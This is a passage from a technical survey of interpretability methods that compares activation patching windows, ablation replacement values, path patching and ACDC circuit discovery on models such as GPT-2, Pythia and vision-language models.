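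Their main analysis used windows of five layers, and the curves for many facts still peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. An average curve with one broad peak can therefore come from facts whose individual curves peak at quite different depths.

They also looked for facts with concentrated effects, meaning that at most three layers besides the highest-scoring one had at least half its score. Only 74 of the 652 facts met this condition. The width of the window affects this count, so the count alone doesn't show that the model spreads nearly all facts over many layers. If a fact depended on a single layer in the middle of the model, all five windows containing that layer would get the same score. Four layers would then tie with the highest, and the fact would not count as concentrated. Restoring single layers would avoid this problem, although the effects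 might be too small to measure reliably.

### Window checks in vision-language models

Some researchers have since repeated patching experiments at several widths, including in models that take both images and text. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied how information from an image reaches the final token, where the model produces its answer. They paired images with different answers to the same question. While the model ran on one image, they replaced the hidden states of the image tokens, question tokens or final token with those from its run on the other image.

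In Qwen3-VL-4B, the final token read an object's identity directly from the image tokens. Patching the question's tokens had no effect on this task at any layer. For the position of one object relative to another, the information first moved into the question's tokens, and the final token read it from there. For the position of a single object, the model used the direct route for simple drawings of shapes and the route through the question for natural photographs.

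The researchers also patched the question's tokens in windows of three layers and at every layer, the widest window possible. The pattern was the same as with one layer. When they patched these tokens at every layer on the drawings, the model gave the answer carried by the question's tokens in 98% of relative-position problems and in none of the object-recognition problems.

Width may still matter for factual recall despite this robustness. Salazar and colleagues patched whole hidden states, which already contain everything that earlier layers have written at those positions. Extending the patch to the next layer therefore mostly overwrites states derived from the ones just patched. Restoring another MLP's output, by contrast, adds a separate contribution to the residual stream, so width should matter more for MLP outputs than for hidden states.

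The content of the rest of the run had a much larger effect than the width of the window. Salazar and colleagues also gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question's tokens from a run on a real image, again at every layer. The model now recognized the object in all the drawings, but in none when the other image was real. The question's tokens contained enough information to identify the object, but the model did not rely on it when a real image supplied a competing answer. A noised run can therefore reveal a route that the model could use but normally doesn't. This is also a possible concern when noise is used to study factual recall.

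In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) traced how two models read exact values from bar charts. They changed one feature of a chart at a time, such as the height of a bar or the assignment of colours in the legend, and restored the corresponding tokens from the original chart, using single layers and windows of two and four layers. The models have 28 and 36 layers, so the widest window covers 14% of one and 11% of the other, compared with 21% for ten layers in GPT-2 XL.

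In the single-layer curves, the effect of restoring the legend faded at earlier layers than the effects of restoring the bar's height or the axis scale. Conclusions about this order depend less on the window's width than conclusions about an exact layer, because a window that blurs all the curves equally should usually preserve their order, except near the ends of the model.

Niu and colleagues also varied how many image tokens they patched, applying the patch before the tokens entered the language model's layers. When they changed the height of a bar in an image given to Qwen2.5-VL, restoring the tokens around its altered top gave a normalized effect of 0.78, while restoring the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33. Enlarging the patch to include the block of nine tokens around each selected one raised the effects to 0.91 and 0.42. Wider layer windows also increased the scores, but here the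 top of the bar remained clearly more important. Niu and colleagues treat the larger patch as a robustness check, not as an estimate of the smallest region that matters.

### Claims about a region and claims about a layer

Patching a ten-layer window supports a claim about a region of the model. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of MLPs 13 to 22 at the subject's last token recovers about a third of the probability that noise removes. The severed-MLP test and the single-layer results for the residual stream point to the same region without using a window of MLP outputs. Together, these results make a reasonable case that MLPs around the middle layers contribute to factual recall in noised runs. It is less certain how much they contribute when another subject replaces the original, because the peak then nearly disappears.

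The same evidence does not show that layer 17 stores facts, that each MLP from 13 to 22 takes part, or that these ten layers are the best set of ten. A sweep tests only adjacent layers, which in GPT-2 XL means 39 complete ten-layer windows out of about 6.5 billion possible sets of ten. Li and Janson's attention results show why this restriction matters, since the three layers with the largest individual effects were not adjacent. They suggest using single-layer results to choose combinations, instead of assuming that adjacent layers work together.

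A claim about one layer requires an intervention on that layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects seem small. If a window is necessary, a researcher can restore it again with one layer left out. If the score hardly changes, the window's effect did not depend on that layer, although another layer may have compensated. If the score drops sharply, the layer matters when the others are also restored, even if restoring it alone has no measurable effect. In the logit example, restoring one layer raises the probability by only 0.011, but leaving it out of the full window lowers the probability by 0.231.

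## What replaces the activation: zeros, averages, noise or another prompt

A patch replaces the original activation with another value. The choice of value matters because it determines which information the patch deletes, and because it may feed later layers information that was never in the prompt. In the factual-recall experiments, using a fitted constant instead of noise was enough to turn a broad rise across attention layers into three distinct peaks.

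### What each replacement deletes

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What it deletes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | Nothing, though later layers may respond to zeros as if they meant something |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies within the set | Roughly, whatever is constant across the set |
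| Resample | Its activation on a random prompt from the task | Information about the current prompt | What the task's prompts share, plus details of the other prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched prompt with a few key tokens changed | What differs between the two prompts | Everything the two prompts share |
| Optimal | A constant fitted to do the least damage | Whatever varies between the task's prompts | A fixed value that suits the task |
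| Noise | Its activation after random noise is added to some token vectors | Part of the information in those tokens | The rest of it, plus a random disturbance |

Papers use different names for these methods. Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for replacing an activation with its value from any other prompt, including a matched prompt. Wang and colleagues ablated IOI heads by replacing their activations with averages over ABC prompts, which combines the mean and counterfactual methods.

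Implementation details can change what a method deletes. IOI prompts differ in length, and at the final position of the longest prompt, the average over all prompts is just that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the average deletes nothing. Li and Janson therefore pool the late positions when they compute averages.

Zeroing a head's output is easy to implement incorrectly. An attention layer in GPT-2 small joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to write the code zeroes one head's section of the vector after this mixing, which deletes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place. With the code corrected, the ranking of all 144 heads on a copying task was nearly the same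 on two separate sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974). But a stable ranking can still be misleading if zeros disrupt the later layers in the same way every time.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. It can remove information the model would have used (deletion) or pass misleading information to later layers (spoofing).

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, and only one component that distinguishes them. Without that component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, measured by KL divergence. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both cases remove the component's information about the original input, so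 the difference in loss comes entirely from spoofing.

Spoofing can also give later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training, because the replacement may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the prompt. Researchers favour closely matched prompts mainly because they reduce this conflict. Such prompts can still make the model respond as if it had been given the other prompt. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads with activations from swapped-name prompts, the model scored the wrong name above the correct one. Deletion alone would have left the two names with about equal scores.

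A patch that makes the model give another prompt's answer is good evidence that the component carries the answer. But it overstates how much worse the model would do without the component, which is a problem if the experiment is meant to measure that.

### The least damaging constant

Optimal ablation tries to measure deletion alone. It sets the component to a constant a\*, chosen as follows:

a\* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

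Here X is a random prompt from the task, M(X) is the model's normal prediction, and M(X, a) is its prediction with the component set to a. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over prompts. No formula gives a\*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

By definition, a\* is the constant replacement with the lowest average loss over the prompts. Drawing the replacement at random, independently of the prompt, cannot do better, because the expected loss is then an average of the losses of the possible values, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest number in it. This result covers zero and mean ablation, which always use one value, and resample ablation, which draws its value from an unrelated prompt. It does not cover counterfactual ablation, which takes its replacement from a prompt matched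 to the current one and so can retain useful information about the current prompt.

Since a\* contains no information about the prompt either, Li and Janson attribute any loss above the loss at a\* to spoofing. However, some spoofing can remain even at a\*. If every value the component could take strongly indicates one particular input, no constant will produce an appropriately uncertain prediction.

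The mean would be the optimal constant replacement if the later layers were linear and the loss were squared error. Zero would be a neutral replacement in a network trained with dropout. But retraining with dropout changes the network under study, and dropout encourages redundancy, which makes behaviour harder to localize.

### Six replacements on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately on IOI, using six kinds of replacement. They measured loss as the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

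| Ablation | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the loss under zero ablation is avoidable without giving the model any more information about the prompt. The share is 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resample ablation.

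The ranking of components changes too. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier measures when researchers can construct suitable prompts. Optimal ablation produces the ranking closest to counterfactual ablation's, and zero ablation produces the one furthest from it. With a correlation of 0.590, a component can still look important under one method and minor under the other. Agreement with counterfactual ablation doesn't prove that a ranking is accurate, because both methods can make the same mistake.

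The optimal and counterfactual losses are close for the median component but differ by a factor of more than eight on average. Based on the figures in the table, the half of the components on which the methods agree most closely can account for at most about 13% of the total counterfactual loss. The two methods therefore rank the components similarly but disagree most about the size of the effect where counterfactual ablation finds the most damage.

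### The verdict on hand-built circuits

The replacement value also affects how good a published circuit looks. Li and Janson ablated everything outside the hand-built circuits for IOI and for choosing a later year. They compared the results with those of circuits that an automated search had optimized for each kind of ablation.

Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built ones and losses that were 84 to 85% lower on IOI and 70 to 84% lower on the later-year task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the hand-built ones had losses only 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on the later-year task. The hand-built circuits therefore look poor under the first three methods but fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation.

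Li and Janson count it in favour of optimal ablation that it rates hand-built circuits more highly. Researchers built these circuits after studying the model closely, so a method that rates them badly is probably measuring spoofing by the ablated components. This argument assumes that the circuits are roughly right, which is part of what the test should establish. Li and Janson also fit a new set of constants for each circuit, which may make up for some of what a weaker circuit lacks.

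"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" tested whether fitted constants could make almost any circuit work. On IOI, random circuits of 400 to 500 connections had an average loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.18 for an optimized circuit. The constants can't perform the task by themselves, but they might still narrow the gap between two reasonable circuits.

### A connection that belongs to one circuit and not the other

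Different replacement values sometimes give different results for reasons unrelated to spoofing, as Miller and colleagues show with a small Tracr model. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the only information the model uses from it is each token's position.

The third token is in third position in every prompt, so an activation from another prompt carries the same positional information, and resample ablation of the connection changes nothing. Replacing the activation with zeros removes that information, and the program fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation, although neither result is a measurement error.

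This had already caused confusion. Conmy and colleagues had included the connection in the "true" circuit, as zero ablation would require, but used that circuit to grade three automated searches based on resample ablation, so the searches appeared to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the searches to work on connections instead of whole components, then graded all three against the connections that resample ablation requires. All three recovered the circuit perfectly.

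They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation, because the replacement value is part of the task's definition. In IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that in place, so the circuit only has to explain how the model chooses between the names.

Under optimal ablation, the positional connection could appear important or unimportant, depending on whether the constant that replaces the activation varies by token position. When Li and Janson ablate single components, they fit a separate constant for each position, and these constants could encode the position perfectly. When they test circuits, they use one constant for all positions, which would remove the positional information. A report that names only the type of ablation can therefore leave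 the task undefined.

### What noise does to the IOI heads

Noise is harder to interpret than the other replacements because it deletes an uncertain amount of information and may also disrupt components it wasn't meant to affect. Zhang and Nanda looked for this disruption in IOI by corrupting the second mention of the repeated name, either with noise or by replacing it with the other name.

On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When the researchers swapped the names, the same pattern held with the names' roles reversed. When they used noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, giving 0.26 to the original right answer and 0.21 to the other.

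Zhang and Nanda take the almost even split in attention as a sign that noise disrupts the Name Movers' mechanism. The split alone is ambiguous, because a head that had only lost the signal about which name to avoid might also divide its attention this way. In that case, the noise would have deleted the signal as intended.

The Name Movers depend largely on the S-Inhibition heads, so restoring those heads' clean outputs should make the Name Movers work normally again. This happened when the corruption swapped names, with a normalized logit difference of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. When the corruption was noise, the difference reached only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention did not return to its usual pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other corrupted information reaches the Name Movers by routes that bypass the S-Inhibition heads.

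Head 0.10 is a Duplicate Token head that normally helps performance, but restoring it in the noise experiments appeared to do harm. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised token vector directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. An experimenter who relied on noise could have wrongly concluded that the head hurts performance.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend swapping tokens where possible and keeping noise for prompts with no suitable counterpart.

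### Activations the network never produces

The worry about noise also applies to other interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create activations outside the range that the network produces on real inputs, even when every number in them comes from a real input.

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with one activation at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measure such shifts in language models under three common kinds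 of intervention.

A patched activation can leave its natural range without causing harm. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 changes nothing downstream. Changing an activation's size is also harmless if later layers use only its sign. Li and Janson point out that the other activations in a network nearly determine any given one, so almost every intervention produces an unnatural combination. A rule against all such combinations would therefore rule out almost all patching.

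In the harmful cases, the intervention switches on parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs of a given kind. Grant and colleagues call these parts hidden pathways. In their example, the outputs of three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to a class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
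|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first type | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second type | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either type | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first type, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second type, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two class A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch moves both types of class B into class A, but for the first type it works only by switching on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. When Grant and colleagues replaced the patched activation with the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, unit 3 became inactive and the patch no longer changed the class.

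The last row, computed from the same weights, shows a problem with averages. Both activations belong to class A, so mean ablation over class A inputs should preserve the class. But neither unit 1 nor unit 2 is active at the midpoint, and the network classifies the average as class B. An average of valid activations may not be valid itself, and mean ablation reliably keeps what the prompts share only if the later layers are close to linear.

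Hidden effects can also depend on context. In an extended version of the example, the patched network outputs class A when another input is below 0.75 and a third class when it is above. Natural activations never produce the third class while that input is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this error. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

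They stress that an unnatural route may not matter if the claim is only that a direction can change the model's answer, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the model normally reaches its answer through that direction.

### What constants and matched prompts can hide

Methods that avoid spoofing can understate a component's role. A fitted constant can replace any part of a component's output that is the same on every prompt. Suppose a head's only job in IOI is to make the model predict a name. A constant would work equally well, so the head's optimal loss would be about zero, even though the model would fail if the head's output were missing. That result is correct when looking for components that respond to differences between prompts, but it wrongly suggests that the model can do the task without the head.

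The constant may also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The transformers that Bruijns and colleagues trained are a reason for caution, since their second attention layer could solve a task that the models normally solved without it. A low optimal loss shows that the model can do well without a component's information, but the model may still normally use that information.

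Matched prompts have a similar limit, because they test only the feature that differs between them. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the scores of all names. If changing the names in the prompt leaves the head's output unchanged, patching the head will not change any metric. If the output changes, patching may change the probability but not the logit difference, because the head raises both names' scores equally.

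Some tasks have no good matched prompts. To study the word "not", a researcher might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra token shifts every later word by one position, so patching position by position from the second prompt into the first would replace the activation for "city" with the one for "a".

Li and Janson's results suggest how much such misalignment raises a circuit's loss. In the later-year task, where all prompts follow one template, the best circuit's loss was 2.7 times as high under resample ablation as under counterfactual ablation. IOI has several templates, so a random prompt usually differs in most of its words, and the ratio was 9.3.

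### Five heads or most of the model

The replacement value matters less in some experiments than in these examples. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Ablating five random heads reduced performance by about 6%.

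Broad conclusions can also hold when the replacement changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero ablation to show that removing the heads and MLPs found for one task harms a second, unrelated task about as much as removing those found for the second task. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

Smaller differences between circuits are less reliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. However, zero ablation could hardly have detected it in the larger models, because zeroing 71 to 95% of the connections reduced accuracy to below 0.4%. The paper concludes that the advantage came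 from the resampled activations, not from real specialization.

A stricter test is whether a circuit works for a whole range of replacement values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) ran this test on small image classifiers, using software that can prove that a network's output stays within set limits. They let the replacement take every value that the ablated parts could produce as the input varied over a continuous range. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed in only 33 to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset. A single bad value makes a circuit fail, so the circuits that failed may still work for most values. Searching with the proof software produced circuits of similar size that always passed, but on one dataset each search took about 90 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. The software cannot yet handle the largest models.

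The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when more of the model is replaced. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for completing Python documentation by ablating with activations from corrupted prompts. With averages instead, the circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The comparison circuits that kept working with other replacement values generally included most of the model's connections. Little was left to replace, so their robustness is weak evidence that they isolate a mechanism.

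## Whole components versus single connections

Most of the experiments so far replaced a component's whole output. Every later component that reads this output then receives the new value, so the patch tests all of the component's outgoing connections at once. Researchers can also change the output for only one of these later components. This finer patch sometimes shows that the connection between two important components is unused.

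### Nodes, edges and paths in a small network

Suppose a network runs three components, A, B and C, in that order. The input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. A copies the input, B copies A, and C outputs three times the value of B. A also has a direct connection to C, but C does not use it. The network's output is A + B + C, which is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

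| Corrupted in the clean run | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | 0 | 5 |
| Node C | 2 | 3 |
| Edge A → output | 4 | 1 |
| Edge A → B | 1 | 4 |
| Edge A → C | 5 | 0 |
| Path A → B → output | 4 | 1 |
| Path A → B → C → output | 2 | 3 |

Patching node A changes the inputs to B, C and the output. Patching the edge from A to B directly changes only B's input, although the change then spreads to everything that depends on B. Patching the path from A through B and C to the output is narrower still, because C receives the value of B computed from the corrupted A, while the output still receives the clean value of B.

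A and C both matter as nodes, but the edge between them has no effect because A influences C only through B. A researcher who patched only nodes might well draw an incorrect arrow from A to C.

In this network, node A's effect is the sum of the effects of its three edges, and the effect of the edge from A to B is the sum of the effects of its two paths. The effects add up because the network only adds and multiplies by constants. When components interact, the effects of the parts may not sum to the effect of the whole.

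A single edge can be patched in a transformer because each component's input is a sum that includes the outputs of earlier components. To patch the edge from A to C, the experimenter subtracts A's clean output from C's input and adds A's corrupted output. Every other component still receives A's clean output.

The number of things to test grows quickly as patching becomes finer. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, but about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Even with one input per head, it has about 10^17 paths from input to output.

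### Path patching step by step

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) turned this idea into a test that researchers can apply to any set of paths. The test works as follows.

1. Write the network as a graph and duplicate every component that has several readers, so that each reader has its own copy. Repeat until every path has its own copy of the input.
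2. State which paths are supposed to be important.
3. Feed the original prompt to the important paths and a different prompt to all the others.
4. Measure how far the output moves from the model's normal output, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Their example has two layers, f0 and f1, and computes f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x occurs four times, once for each path, so the duplicated network is:

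f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f1 uses what f0 writes, the researcher replaces x₃ and leaves the other three inputs unchanged. The output may not change even if f0 and f1 are both important. In a transformer, this can happen when f1 is an attention layer that reads from directions of the residual stream that f0 doesn't write to.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. The researchers tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs, using 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. A hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than assuming the two induction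 heads don't matter, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every token.

| Paths counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the standard account | 28.2% |
| Also what other first-layer heads write about the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also information about the last few tokens, not just one | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head repeat tokens regardless of what preceded them | 73.5% |

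All four hypotheses include the same two induction heads, so a test that kept those heads' whole outputs would give every hypothesis a score of 100%. The path-level scores show that the standard account includes the right heads but omits much of their input.

A high path patching score shows that the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the model's output, but not that they are all the paths the model uses. The paper illustrates this with several identical components that vote, where the majority decides the output. Any set that contains a majority reproduces the output perfectly, so with five components, each of the ten possible sets of three gets a perfect score.

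Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit with a narrower procedure that is also called "path patching." They chose a sending head and one or more receivers. They then ran the model on the original prompt, but replaced the sender's output with its output from another prompt and froze all other heads at their original values. They saved what the receivers computed and, in a final run, overwrote only the receivers with those saved values. This excludes every route through a third head, but the MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through several MLPs. Miller and colleagues classify this procedure as edge patching. Whether a connection is a single edge or a longer path depends on which components the researcher counts as nodes.

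### Automating the search for edges

Testing edges by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges automatically.

1. The researcher chooses the graph, the clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.
2. Starting at the output, the algorithm takes each incoming edge in turn, from later layers to earlier ones.
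3. It replaces that edge's activation with the corrupted value, keeps all previous removals in place, and measures the KL divergence from the full model's prediction.
4. If the removal raises the divergence by less than τ, the edge stays removed. Otherwise the algorithm puts it back.
5. The algorithm then moves back to the next component and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

In the three-component network, suppose the threshold is a drop of 1.5 in the output. ACDC keeps the edge from C to the output, because removing it would lower the output by 3. It removes the edges from B and A to the output, each of which lowers the output by only 1, and the unused edge from A to C. The chain from A through B to C remains, with an output of 3. The total drop of 2 exceeds the threshold because ACDC applies the threshold to each removal separately. In a network with thousands of edges, many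 small drops can add up.

Each test depends on the earlier removals, so the order of the tests can also matter. Conmy and colleagues found that it changed the result in one of their tasks.

On the task of choosing a later year, one run kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On IOI, a run with the threshold τ set to 0.0575 kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the published circuit. Recovering the Negative Name Movers required lowering τ to about 0.004, and that run kept 443 edges, including some from heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. With edges scored by logit difference instead of KL divergence, the search missed the Negative Name Movers at every threshold, because removing a harmful head improves the logit difference.

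The paper also compares a set of heads with a set of edges between nearly the same heads. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model. They suggested its connections but had no software to test them, so they tested the heads as whole components. Conmy and colleagues scored both versions.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
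|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Published heads with all connections between them | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Only the proposed connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Restricting the circuit to the proposed connections makes it clearly worse, so the heads' score partly reflects connections that the explanation doesn't mention. But including more connections doesn't guarantee a better score, since the 258 that ACDC found come closer to the full model than the 464 between the published heads.

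Some automated methods score only nodes and then include every edge between two high-scoring nodes. Miller and colleagues point out that such a method may be unable to rank edges correctly, as the edge from A to C illustrates.

### The IOI circuit re-evaluated

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when everything else is ablated. They specified the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues repeated the test and varied its settings.

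| Change to the test | Circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from an ABC prompt instead of averages | Lower, but significantly so only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Consistently lower |
| Compute the averages from more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

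With edge ablation at specific positions, the median score is well above 100%, so the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test best represents the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%.

They don't explain why edge ablation raises the score. Node ablation leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those outside the proposed circuit. If cutting these extra connections raises the logit difference, they probably work against the right answer on balance. In the Python circuit, cutting extra connections had the opposite effect. Testing a set of edges as if it were a set of heads can therefore make it look either better or worse than it is.

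The last row of the table concerns only the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first and then dividing gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which keeps prompts with small full-model logit differences from dominating the result but hides how unevenly the circuit performs across prompts.

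Scores vary widely across prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. Scores are also higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence than when it comes second. A circuit can match the model on average because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others. Miller and colleagues suggest reporting the worst case along with the average. They also recommend matching the ablation to the way the researcher defines the circuit, by ablating edges if it is defined by edges and distinguishing token positions if it is defined at specific ones.

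### Seventy-five circuits for one task

If the score depends so much on the settings, the circuit that a search returns may too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task and the search method fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. The model reads five random tokens, a target, ten distractors, and then the same five tokens again, after which it should predict the target. Copying works the same way for common and rare tokens, so the task doesn't require separate mechanisms.

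The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, using only lowercase words and matching word length across bands. A fifth, mixed condition drew tokens from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times per condition on newly sampled tokens, producing 75 circuits in total. They chose each model's pruning threshold on the mixed condition so that it couldn't favour any one band.

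The circuits looked specialized. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens had more edges. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges served one band in particular, they should mainly raise accuracy on that band. In the table, overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, and gain is the rise in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

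| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The edges supposedly specific to one band helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as their own. Equal numbers of random edges added at most 0.03. The small remaining advantage on the circuit's own band depends on the replacement value. Circuits transfer better from rare to common tokens, probably because the rare-token circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others.

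The edges common to all five conditions alone retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

Replacing the models' residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band gave a similar result without relying on the circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

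### Keeping every outgoing edge

The same study measured the effect of keeping more connections than the search selected. Its source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of every component with at least one selected edge, while its edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

On the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. An incomplete set of edges can therefore look almost perfect at the source level, because that test also supplies the missing edges.

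The 85-point figure applies to this common core, not to full circuits. The largest model's full circuits already average 88% accuracy at the edge level, so source-level scoring can raise that average by at most 12 points. Source-level scores are most inflated where the selected edges are most inadequate, which makes them particularly unreliable for judging whether a small core is enough.

### Could the tests have detected real specialization?

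A null result like this is informative only if the method can detect a difference when one exists. The researchers built a task in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. The model either copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a memorized table.

The researchers trained ten small four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating the later MLPs did the reverse. So before running ACDC, they knew that the two rules used different components.

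The search detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Circuit size alone would produce an overlap of 0.141. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −6%, compared with 81 to 97% across frequency bands. The tests can therefore detect a clean division between attention and MLPs in a small model, but they might still miss two partly overlapping mechanisms in a trained language model.

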